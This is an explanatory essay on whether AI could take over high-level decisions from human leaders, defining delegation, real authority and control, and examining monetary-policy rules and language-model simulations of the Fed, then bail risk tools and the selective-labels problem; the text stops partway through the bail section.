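# Could AI take over high-level decisions from human leaders, and what would control mean then?

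## What it means to hand over a decision, to be in control and to decide well

Delegating high-level decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting computer systems do part of the decision-making that political leaders, judges, central bankers and military commanders do for a country or an institution. AI here means any machine-based system that works out predictions, recommendations or decisions from the data it receives. Many American judges consult computed risk scores when they rule on bail. The Australian government let software raise debts against people on welfare. Albania has named an AI system a minister, and the United Arab Emirates has given its cabinet an AI adviser.

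People disagree about whether handing decisions to AI takes control away from human leaders, partly because they use "loss of control" to mean different things. Some mean that a machine stops obeying. Others mean that officials still sign but no longer decide, or that nobody can say who is responsible for a harm. Still others think people lose nothing by handing decisions to machines, because routine, habit and earlier causes already determine what humans decide. Checking any of these claims against a real case requires some agreement on what delegation, authority and control are, and on what makes a decision good.

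### The stages of a decision

A decision has at least five stages. Someone sets the goal, someone frames the options, someone chooses, someone carries out the choice, and someone reviews the result. In a town on a flooding river, for example, the goal may be to save as many lives as possible or to keep the hospital running. The options may be three evacuation plans. The mayor picks one, police and bus drivers carry it out, and an inquiry reviews the result some weeks later.

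Delegation means letting another agent, or a machine, perform any one or more of those stages. The mayor might let a computer draw up the plans, then choose one herself. She might set a rule in advance that software opens the floodgates once the water passes a certain mark, and keep only the tasks of setting the goal and reviewing the results. Or she might do everything herself except compare the plan with the results, and leave that to a machine.

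Engineers have used a similar division for decades. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and proposed that designers could automate each to a different degree within one system. Their list leaves out setting the purpose and reviewing the result, two of the stages that matter most in government. They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A mayor who no longer draws up plans, for example, now has to judge plans she did not make.

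The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) observed that large corporations, professional partnerships and nonprofits all separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from the people who approve and monitor them. The separation is a check on managers who spend other people's money. Software that both proposes a policy and reports on its success would remove that check, even if everyone kept their job title.

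Ordinary users also seem to think in stages. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a 2026 study of what people want from AI agents, participants judged separately how much work an AI should carry out, how closely humans should stay involved, how far the AI should lead and where authority over consequential decisions should rest. These are preferences, though, and stages that people want to keep separate can still merge in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, then describes a legal case in which a score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, counted as the decision because the lender simply adopted it.

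### Formal and real authority

Suppose a minister has 400 items to approve in a two-hour session, which leaves 18 seconds for each. Legally, every approval is hers, and she could refuse any item. But 18 seconds is about enough to read a title and a recommendation, and hardly enough to find a mistake in either. If she spends six minutes on each of the ten items that worry her most, she has about nine seconds for each of the other 390.

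The minister has formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. Real authority is effective influence over the decision, whoever signs. The distinction comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which also explains how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority. In its model, a superior and a subordinate must pick one project, or none, from a set of candidates that initially look alike. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she likes best and has real as well as formal authority. Otherwise, overruling her subordinate would mean choosing at random, and at least one candidate is bad enough that this isn't worth the risk. She therefore accepts his proposal, provided their interests overlap to some extent.

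On this account, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to ignorance, so telling the minister to be more conscientious will not help much unless she also gets more time, fewer items or better information. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common in government.

They also see a benefit in letting it move, because a subordinate who expects his proposals to survive works harder to find good ones. Software needs no such encouragement, but the argument about information applies to it very well, because a system that has processed all 400 files will nearly always have more information about them than the person who signs. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can add to the effect.

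More time would not be enough to restore the minister's authority if someone else chooses the options. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, points out in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers still give final approval. The paper concerns language models. These are AI systems trained on text, and they produce answers, plans or actions from written instructions. The company that sells the model trains it towards certain values, the client organisation writes its standing instructions, and the user asks it questions. Clients and users can shift the model's recommendations only within limits that the training sets and they cannot change.

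Park gives a way to measure how tight the limits are. If a model, asked in neutral terms, recommends option B over option A in a share *p* of its runs, its distribution of answers has to move by at least ½ ln[1/(4*p*(1−*p*))] to reach an even split. This is measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The minimum is about 0.51 for a model that favours B 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. If the vendor's training allows less movement than that, no rewording of the question will reverse the advice.

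In experiments with 20 two-option scenarios, Park found that this kind of training made Meta's Llama model much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, but the evidence for them is indirect because outsiders cannot compare them with versions without this training. Some rigidity is welcome, because the same limits stop a model from recommending harmful things. A government could also train and run its own model, which Park does not consider. The government, or at least its engineers, would then choose the limits.

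### Control as setting and reaching goals

Real authority concerns one decision at a time, while control is broader. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that writers on the subject rarely say what people would lose, and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be ones that would come about anyway, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. A lottery winner does not control the draw either, because luck cannot reliably produce a win.

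They derive four requirements from this. The first is that whoever is in control can set goals and change them when circumstances change or a goal turns out to be a mistake. A government that depends on a computer system it can't redirect or afford to replace has lost some control in this sense, even if the system works perfectly.

Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, then measures again. Governments do the same with statistics, meetings and laws. The loop fails if any part fails, so a minister with excellent judgement but false figures is not in control.

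Control also requires capacity. According to the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in 1956, a system that regulates something needs a range of responses wide enough to match the disturbances it will meet. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this test, as does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year. The number of disturbances matters too, since an office that handles one complaint well may be overwhelmed by a thousand at once. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only the latter counts. The minister with 400 items can formally refuse any of them, but if she never does, her power to refuse corrects no errors.

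Finally, subordinates' goals must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of those above them. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for parcels delivered and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver could then scan the barcode, keep the parcel and collect the bonus. Tighter rules would help, but they would also reduce capacity, because a driver who may never depart from the plan cannot get round a closed road.

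Delegation therefore need not reduce control. The company does not steer the van, and it would deliver fewer parcels if it tried. Control always belongs to someone and applies to something at a particular level, and giving it up at a low level can be the way to keep it at a high one. Control also comes in degrees. An organisation that set a reasonable goal and had a good system for reaching it was in control of that goal, even if bad luck made it fail.

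A weakness of Chin and colleagues' definition is that what counts as attainable and reliable depends on the context and on the judgment of those who set the goal. A ministry that quietly lowered its goals to what its software could deliver would still meet them, and might look fully in control while the software's limits shaped its policy.

### Meaningful human control

A different tradition starts from responsibility. In debates about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, campaigners and diplomats began to demand "meaningful human control" without saying exactly what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for what they do.

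They call one condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or the facts did. Good results do not prove that a system meets this condition. They cite a program that was very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but turned out to be detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

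The other condition is tracing, which requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in a position to prevent the accident, because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Being "in the loop" is also not enough if the person only presses a button when a light comes on, and spending eighteen seconds on each item is not far from that.

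People have immediate intentions, such as sending a draft or scheduling a meeting, and longer-term reasons behind them, which complicates tracking. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that a system can follow the intentions perfectly and still fail to serve the reasons. An AI assistant might clear the minister's pile exactly as she asked every week while policy drifts away from what she took office to do.

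The two accounts of control can conflict. Suppose the flooded town buys a dispatch system for its rescue boats. The boats reach people in time, year after year, and the town council can change the priorities whenever it likes. But nobody at the council or the vendor understands why the boats go where they go, or expects to answer for it if they go to the wrong street. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the council is in control of its goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would disagree, since they hold that a system can be efficient, and even achieve worthy human goals, without being under meaningful human control.

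The opposite mismatch is also possible. A rescue chief may understand her equipment thoroughly and accept full responsibility for it, but have far too few boats. She meets the tracing condition, but lacks control by the other definition because she cannot reliably save people.

The two accounts differ less over tracking than they seem to. The program that detected snow would also fail Ashby's test, because it had no correct response to a husky in winter. The accounts differ mainly over tracing. Chin and colleagues ask whether an institution, which may be a company, a state or even an AI, can achieve its aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a human being who understands the system and answers for what it does. They are also less clear than Chin and colleagues about whether control comes in degrees. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes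 that their account leaves open whether control is all-or-nothing.

The two accounts agree that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the result she wanted, has meaningful human control over the weapon. A person can have either kind of control and still pursue bad goals, so judging the quality of a decision requires a separate standard.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

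We can judge a decision by its process, its expected result or its outcome. Judging the process means asking whether the people deciding gathered the evidence they could get, considered serious alternatives and listened to objections. The expected result is how well the chosen option could be expected to do on average, given what they knew, and the outcome is what actually happened. For comparing leaders with machines, decision quality means how good the choice was given the aims and the information available. Process and expected result bear on this directly, while the outcome is only evidence of it.

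Suppose 100 people are trapped and there are two rescue plans. The bold plan has a 90% chance of saving all of them and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The cautious plan saves 80 for certain. The bold plan saves 0.9 × 100 = 90 people on average, so it is the better choice if the aim is to save the most lives on average.

Suppose the official in charge chooses the bold plan and it fails. A hundred people die, 80 of whom the cautious plan would have saved. The choice was still a good one, because nobody could have known beforehand that this would be the one time in ten when the plan fails. An official who faced ten separate emergencies of this kind and chose the bold plan each time would have a 65% chance of at least one such disaster, but she would expect to save 900 people, compared with 800 under the cautious plan. A poor process can also lead to a good outcome, as it would if she chose the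 bold plan without asking anyone about the odds and everyone lived.

Outcomes are still evidence. If the true chance of success was only 50%, not 90%, failure was five times as likely, so one failure is a reason to look again at how someone arrived at the estimate. One failure cannot settle whether the estimate was wrong, but the outcomes of thousands of similar decisions can come close, which is why it is easier to test a method for deciding bail than a method for deciding on war.

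All of this assumed an aim, and a different aim can change the ranking even if every fact and probability stays the same. If the aim is to make sure that at least half the people survive, the cautious plan is better, because it is certain to succeed and the bold plan succeeds only nine times in ten. If the aim is to save everyone, only the bold plan can succeed. More generally, the cautious plan is better if saving 80 people is worth more than nine tenths as much as saving 100, counting a rescue that saves nobody as zero. Somebody has to choose how much saving 80 is worth relative to saving 100, because more data will not settle it.

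Decisions can't be scored until somebody has chosen an aim. Anyone who says that an algorithm decides better than a minister has already adopted one, perhaps without noticing. The aim may even be built into the software. When Park had models rank the interests of different groups affected by a business decision, the vendor's training shifted the priorities implied by the models' answers but did not make those priorities neutral.

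### Three senses of "programmed"

The view that people lose nothing by handing over decisions, because human decisions are already programmed, confuses three meanings of "programmed". In the first, someone has written the decision as computer code for a machine to execute. In the second, an organisation's routine fixes in advance what its staff will do or propose. The third is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. A government can rewrite code or abolish a routine but can't change the past, so a point that holds for one meaning may well not hold for another.

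### Five questions for judging a case

1. Who sets the goal? This includes whoever fixes the trade-offs inside the software, which may be a vendor that no voter or minister has dealt with.
2. Who frames the options? A free choice among three plans is worth less if the best plan never reached the table.
3. Who can refuse, and at what cost? An override is a human decision that departs from a machine's recommendation. If overriding takes an hour and a written justification while agreeing takes one click, the right to refuse will mostly go unused.
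4. Who would notice a bad decision? Someone has to compare results with aims, preferably someone other than the person or machine that made the proposal, and soon enough to change course.
5. Who answers for it? There should be a person who understood what the system could do and knew beforehand that the consequences would be theirs to explain.

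## Interest rates: should a formula replace the committee?

Central banks influence borrowing, spending and prices by setting a short-term interest rate. In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee, part of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), sets the rate. Its 12 voting members meet eight times a year. When they raise the rate, loans cost more, so people and firms spend less. Prices then rise more slowly, but some people lose their jobs. When they lower it, employment tends to rise, and inflation tends to rise later.

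Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether a rule should make this choice instead. Their proposals are exact enough to test on past data, which is rare for decisions at this level.

### A fixed rate of money growth

Henry Simons, who led a group of economists at the University of Chicago, thought the Fed's choices in the late 1920s and the 1930s had worsened booms and slumps by making policy hard to predict. He wanted a rule requiring the authorities to keep wholesale prices stable, as Dellas and Tavlas recount in *Friedman and the Bernanke-Taylor Debate on Rules versus Constrained Discretion* (2016). Such a rule sets the goal but lets officials decide how to reach it.

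Milton Friedman, a former student of Simons, came to want a rule for the instrument itself. In 1958 he proposed to a committee of Congress that the money supply, roughly cash plus bank deposits and reserves, should grow by 3 to 5% a year whatever the economy was doing. Output had grown by a little over 3% a year on average, so money growing at about that pace should keep prices roughly stable. His main evidence against leaving the choice to officials was the Great Depression, when the Fed let the money supply fall by more than a third between 1929 and 1933 while banks failed.

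Another economist, Clark Warburton, blamed this on incompetence. Friedman replied in a 1951 letter that better officials would not solve the problem, because nobody could count on governments to choose or keep them. Good policy often means doing the opposite of what everyone else is doing, which tends to make officials unpopular.

He took this further in a talk to members of Congress, published as *Monetary Policy Structures* (Friedman, 1984). If the Fed only increased the money supply by 3% a year, he said, it would be a modest accounting agency, and "you might as well replace it with a computer." He thought the Fed had never taken his advice because nobody would rank the head of such an agency among the most important people in the country. He also found it intolerable that unelected officials could cause a major inflation or recession, so in his view a rule would take power from those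 officials without taking any from the public.

But someone would still have to decide what counts as money. In the same talk, Friedman said he had adjusted his figures because new interest-paying bank accounts had led people to hold about 11% more money than they otherwise would. He then forecast inflation of 6 to 8% by the end of 1984, but it turned out to be about 4%. If a computer had been following his rule, someone would have had to make the same sort of adjustments for it.

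### The Taylor rule

By the early 1990s most research favoured rules that respond to the state of the economy. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, described a comparison of nine economic models in which rules that reacted directly to prices and output kept both steadier than rules that targeted the money supply or the exchange rate. The models disagreed about the exact numbers, so he chose round ones to represent the research:

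rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

The rate is the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. Inflation is the rise in prices over the past year. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its trend. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target, and the last 2 is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that Taylor assumed would suit a steadily growing economy. If inflation is 2% and the gap is zero, the rule gives 4%. Each extra point of inflation adds one and a half points to the rate, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

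Suppose inflation is 3% and output is 1% above trend:

3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 2 = 6.0%

Now suppose inflation is the same but output is 2% below trend:

3 + 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 2 = 4.5%

Nobody can measure the gap directly, because it depends on how much the economy could sustainably produce. Two competent teams might well estimate it at +1 and −2 for the same quarter. That difference would change the formula's rate by 1.5 points, or six of the quarter-point steps in which the Fed usually changes the rate. The coefficients are also open to dispute. According to Dellas and Tavlas, the former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke pointed out that in practice the Fed has responded to the gap with a coefficient closer to 1. With a coefficient of 1, the two teams' rates would be 6.5% and 3.5%, twice as far apart as before.

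Statisticians also keep revising the figures for years. The economist Athanasios Orphanides, whose work on these revisions Dellas and Tavlas cite, made economists take the problem seriously. The rule's recommendations differ considerably depending on whether economists use the revised data or the data policymakers had at the time, and they can still change substantially a year after the quarter in question. An economist who shows today that the rule would have worked well in some past year may therefore have used numbers that no committee or computer could have had then.

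Even the choice of price index can change the rate a formula gives. Taylor has accused the Fed of keeping rates too low from about 2003 and so feeding the housing bubble that ended in the crisis of 2007–08. Bernanke disagrees. Their calculations differ mostly because Taylor used past consumer price inflation and Bernanke used forecasts of a different index.

Taylor wrote that operating a policy rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer", because someone has to tell a lasting rise in prices from a temporary one and estimate what the economy can produce. His formula closely matched the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992, except after the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Fed cut rates to calm the markets. He wanted officials to adopt a plan for how policy would respond to events and stick to it for years. He later conceded, in *Rules Versus Discretion* (Taylor, 2017),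 that the line between following a rule and using discretion is hard to draw in practice.

### Who decides which misses matter most

Comparing rules, or comparing a rule with a committee, requires a score. Economists usually use a loss function, a formula that measures how far results fall short of stated aims. A simple one is

loss = (inflation − 2)² + *w* × (output gap)²

A lower value is better. Squaring makes a miss of two points count four times as much as a miss of one. The weight *w* sets how much a miss on output matters compared with a miss on inflation.

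Suppose prices are rising too fast while output is already below trend. If the committee raises the rate, it expects inflation of 3% and an output gap of −2. If it waits, it expects inflation of 4% and a gap of −1. With *w* at 0.5, raising gives a loss of 1 + 2 = 3 and waiting gives 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, so the committee should raise. With *w* at 2, the losses are 9 and 6, so it should wait. With *w* at 1, the options tie. As with the two rescue plans, the ranking depends on the aim, and the committee cannot get *w* from more data.

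A low value of *w* favours people whose savings or fixed incomes lose value when prices rise, and a high one favours people who would otherwise lose their jobs. Congress has told the Fed to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, but hasn't said how much of one to give up for the other. Using squares is also a choice, because it treats inflation of 1% as just as bad as inflation of 3%.

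In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) use a loss function of this kind to score the policies a language model picks in simulated economies. In preliminary tests with hand-picked policies, a small rate rise during stagflation, when inflation is high and output weak, slightly reduced the loss under weights that favoured fighting inflation. A rise ten times as large increased the loss under their standard weights. They conclude that how well a policy scores depends on the weights, though the size of the rise also differed between the tests. If someone trains a model to minimise such a loss, whoever sets the weights decides much of the policy before training starts.

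Economic models can make the trade-off clearer. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland summarise the best rules for a given model as a curve, along which steadier output means less steady inflation. They want a simple rule that does reasonably well in many models, since nobody knows which model is right. Someone who answers to the public still has to pick a point on the curve. Keech (1992), in *Rules, Discretion, and Accountability in Macroeconomic Policymaking*, connects the arguments for rules to delegation and accountability in representative government.

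### Why a free committee can do worse than a bound one

Friedman's case rested on officials' limited knowledge and self-interest. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a committee that understands the economy perfectly and wants only what is best for the public can do worse if it is free to choose afresh each time than if it were bound by a rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody lived there, and it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, its best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the defences. A law against building there would have led to a better result, even though the government made the best available choice at every stage.

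Their main example is inflation. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper for firms, so they hire more people. Unemployment therefore falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected.

In a made-up example, normal unemployment is 5%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. The committee scores each year by squaring inflation and adding four times unemployment, and it wants the lowest score.

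| Inflation people expect | Inflation the committee delivers | Unemployment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 24 |
| 2% | 0% | 7% | 28 |

1. The committee promises zero inflation. If people believe it and it keeps its word, the score is 20.
2. Once people have settled their wages, though, 2% inflation would cut unemployment to 3% and improve the score to 16. A committee that is free to choose will do this.
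3. People understand the committee's aims as well as it does, so they expect 2% from the start. Nobody is surprised, unemployment stays at 5%, and the score is 24.
4. The committee can't get out of this by delivering zero inflation after all. People expected 2%, so unemployment would rise to 7% and the score to 28.

The free committee ends up with 24. A committee that could not break its promise would have had 20, with the same unemployment and no inflation. The difference is the value of commitment, which means giving up later freedom of choice to make a promise or threat believable. (Plans to automate military retaliation rely on the same logic.) Greater intelligence would not help, because an AI that worked out the best rate at every meeting, even with perfect forecasts, would also end up with 24.

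The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that policymakers can commit to a rule and still respond differently to different circumstances, as long as they fix the responses in advance. The Taylor rule would be such a commitment if the Fed could bind itself to it.

The argument holds only if the committee is tempted to push unemployment below its normal level, because otherwise it has no reason to spring surprises. People must also be able to forecast policy reasonably well, although Kydland and Prescott say partial success is enough. And because a rule is only as binding as the institution behind it, putting it in a computer adds nothing if the government can reprogram the computer before the next meeting. Friedman saw this problem, and by 1984 he wanted a constitutional amendment to stop the government from creating any more of the cash and reserves that support the rest of the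 money supply.

Most proposals since then have been milder. Bernanke favours "constrained discretion", in which the central bank commits to goals such as an inflation rate but stays free to choose how to reach them. Taylor objects that a goal alone is not a strategy. In 2016 he and other economists backed legislation that would have made the Fed choose a rule and justify any departure from it, as *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate* recounts. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 that would have required reports on a rule similar to Taylor's, according to *Improving the use of discretion in monetary policy*, but it never became law. Under such a law the committee could override the formula whenever it liked, but it would have to explain why in public.

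### Predicting the committee and replacing it

A newer approach is to simulate the committee. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this with several copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. An "analyst" estimates from market prices how likely traders think a rise or a cut is. An "economist" then writes three options, typically one favouring lower rates, one neutral and one favouring higher rates. Three "members" represent types that the researchers found by grouping past committee members. The simulated members read economic statistics, the Fed's reports on regional business conditions and a chart of where the real members expect rates to go, then discuss the options and vote.

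The best version correctly predicted the decisions at 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. At the other meeting, it got the direction right but missed the size of the change by a quarter of a percentage point. Predicting "no change" every time would have been right at nine meetings.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the simulated debate, because the members had the traders' odds, and traders are often nearly certain of the result two days before a meeting. Hou and colleagues compared FedSight with other forecasting models but not with those odds alone.

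Some of the decisions may also have been in the model's training data. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the end of the training data for the original GPT-4o, and six of the 16 meetings took place before then. Hou and colleagues don't state a training cutoff. They argue that their agents reason from the data supplied and do not rely on memory, but telling a model to reason doesn't prevent it from drawing on its training data. FedSight also got all eight decisions of 2018 right, and those were certainly old enough to have been in that data.

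A harder test gave much worse results. Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, picked 60 meetings since 2000, leaving out those where the decision was the same as at the meeting before or after. Seven copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with outlooks ranging from strongly in favour of high rates to strongly in favour of low ones, debated for up to ten rounds without seeing market odds. They were right 31 times, while always answering "hold" would have been right 30 times. They never mistook a rise for a cut, and debate improved on a simple vote, but their score was far below the earlier 15 out of 16. The prompts gave the month, so these models could also have drawn on memorised information, though it evidently did not help them much. Newer models might do far better, but they would also have memorised more of the past.

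A short formula can also do well at this. In *OptScientist*, Ma, Liang and Zhu (2026) had an AI system search for a rule behind the Fed's quarterly decisions. The rule it found has 11 numerical parameters and correctly classified 78.6% of later quarters on a five-step scale from large cuts to large rises, compared with 70.5% for the best method that relied on a language model. Under the rule, rates rise when the economy is strong, fall when the financial system is fragile, and tend to keep moving in the direction of the last change. This last tendency may partly be organisational routine.

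Ma and colleagues' formula recovers what they aptly call the committee's "subjective target", which is what the committee was trying to do, whether or not that was wise. The Fed kept its rate near zero until March 2022, by which time consumer prices were rising by almost 8% a year. Using the data and forecasts available at the time, Orphanides finds that the only time the Fed has persistently departed from a simple rule since the early 1990s was around what he calls its "post-pandemic policy error". A system that predicted the committee's decisions in that period with 100% accuracy would have made the same error.

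Judging whether the decisions were good means estimating what other decisions would have led to, then scoring the results with a loss function. The estimating is difficult because people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a model fitted to behaviour under the old policy may be wrong about behaviour under a new one. Kydland and Prescott stress this point, which they take from the economist Robert Lucas. FedSight has an additional problem as a replacement, because two of its inputs are the real members' expectations and the market's bets on what those members will do. Neither would exist without the committee.

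### Judgment in 2008 and 2020

Emergencies are the best argument for keeping a committee. In late 2008 the Fed cut its rate almost to zero, lent to the insurer AIG and bought large amounts of mortgage debt. The Taylor rule can't guide the last two because it produces only an interest rate, and in a deep slump even that may be of no use. With inflation at 1% and an output gap of −7%, the rule gives a negative rate: 1 − 3.5 − 0.5 + 2 = −1%.

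In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the economy, the Fed cut its rate by half a point on the 3rd and by a full point on the 15th, both times outside its regular schedule. The first official estimate of output for that quarter came out on 29 April. A formula that depended on that estimate could not have responded until more than six weeks after the second cut.

Some of this is an argument against simple formulas but not against machines. The rule that Ma and colleagues found already responds to financial stress, and a language model can read the news as quickly as any official. Either might have recommended a rate cut in time. Lending public money to one insurer is harder to hand over to a machine, because it favours some firms over others and somebody has to defend it to Congress.

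Supporters of rules can answer that discretion caused some of these emergencies. If Taylor is right about 2003, the committee in 2008 was dealing with damage it had helped cause, and in the early 1930s a committee that was free to act let the banks fail. The years after 2020 give some support to both sides. With inflation at 7.9%, as in February 2022, and no output gap, the Taylor rule gives a rate of almost 13%. Rates near zero were far too low, as the rule implied, but the Fed never went above 5.5% and inflation still fell to about 3% by the middle of 2023.

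One compromise is to follow a rule in ordinary times and suspend it in a crisis. Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue, and in the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866 the panic eased only after the government suspended the limit. But this also weakened the commitment to the rule, because after 1847 people expected the government to suspend the limit again if a crisis got bad enough.

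## Bail: measuring whether judges or algorithms decide better

Few public decisions have let researchers compare human and machine choices on as much data as bail. The Fed makes eight scheduled rate decisions a year, which leaves few cases for testing whether a formula would do better, while a bail judge in a busy American city can get through eight cases in 40 minutes. The court's files show what the judge knew about each defendant, what the judge decided and, if the defendant was released, whether they came back for trial. One bail ruling matters far less to a country than an interest rate, but many bail courts already work the way governments usually promise AI will be used, with software recommending and a human deciding.

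### What the judge decides and what the score predicts

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. She can release him on a promise to return, add conditions such as reporting to an officer, or set cash bail, a sum he must deposit to go free. She can also detain him outright, and setting bail higher than he can pay often has the same effect. Guilt and punishment are decided at later hearings. In the courts researchers have studied most closely, bail judges are legally supposed to consider little except whether the defendant would miss court or get arrested again.

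With an aim this narrow, much depends on prediction, and many courts give judges a computed score to help. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses nine factors covering age and criminal history, and leaves out race and sex. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence on six-level scales, and adds a warning flag for violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, based partly on how much misbehaviour the local authorities will tolerate. A person has to choose that level of tolerance, just as a person has to choose the weight *w* in a central bank's loss function.

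*Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that most such tools use old-fashioned statistics and no machine learning. It cites an earlier review in which studies of six pretrial tools gave scores of 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, a tool in that range would rate the first as riskier about two times in three. Tools with this accuracy are useful but still make many mistakes.

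Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that a tool can predict fairly well without predicting better than judges, and predict better than judges without improving their decisions. The tool's accuracy, its accuracy compared with judges, and its effect on their decisions therefore each need a separate test.

### Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done

Any test comparing judges with algorithms is missing some data. The court learns whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases him, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's choices determine which cases have a known result.

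Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. The judge releases 60, and 6 of them (10%) miss court. We can't tell from their records how many of the 40 she jailed would also have missed court, because she may have jailed them for a reason the score doesn't include. If she jailed them because they had told the police they were about to leave the state, perhaps 20 would have missed court, and an algorithm that released all 100 would have 26 no-shows. If she jailed them because she disliked how they looked, their rate could be about 10% too, which would add 4 no-shows for a total of 10.

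The way out depends on two facts about courts. Cases often go to whichever judge is on duty, so different judges see similar mixes of defendants, and some judges are much more lenient than others. In this made-up example, each judge sees 1,000 people:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| Missed court | 135 | 84 | 63 |

The algorithm's column comes from the lenient judge's cases. Researchers take the 900 people she released, whose outcomes are all known, and have the algorithm choose 200 of them to jail, starting with the riskiest. That leaves 700 people, the same number the strict judge released, and 63 of them missed court. The algorithm therefore had 25% fewer no-shows than the strict judge with the same number of people jailed. It had some help, because the lenient judge had already chosen the first 100 people to jail.

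We can also use the same two judges to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done. Among the people they released, 15% missed court when the release rate was 90%, and 12% when it was 70%. Extending that line to a release rate of 100% gives 16.5%, or 165 no-shows if everyone had been released. The strict judge had 84 no-shows, so about 81 of the 300 people she jailed would have missed court and the other 219 would have turned up. This estimate is little better than a guess with two judges, but it is much more reliable with dozens, some of whom release nearly everyone.

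*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) still treats the missing results as an obstacle to training and testing bail software. Training a model to agree with past judges avoids this problem, but the model then only predicts what a judge would decide, as FedSight did with the Fed, and doesn't assess whether the decision was right.

### Could an algorithm have done better than the judges?

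*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to find out. It used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Their algorithm built a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and they used differences in leniency between judges to fill the gap in the data. In simulations, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, letting the algorithm decide reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant missing court. The figures are given as "up to" because the gains depend on assumptions about the people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Someone would still have to choose between less crime and less jailing, or settle on a mixture.

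The study also showed how the judges went wrong. The extra people jailed by strict judges came from across the range of risk. They would have been the next riskiest if strict judges differed from lenient ones only in how much risk they would accept. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor and to treat low-risk people facing a serious charge as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their usual habits but not their lapses.

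That result fits older research on British courts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) recounts how a short decision tree with a few cues accurately modeled bail decisions there. Judges may already follow something close to an unwritten rule, though they apply it unevenly.

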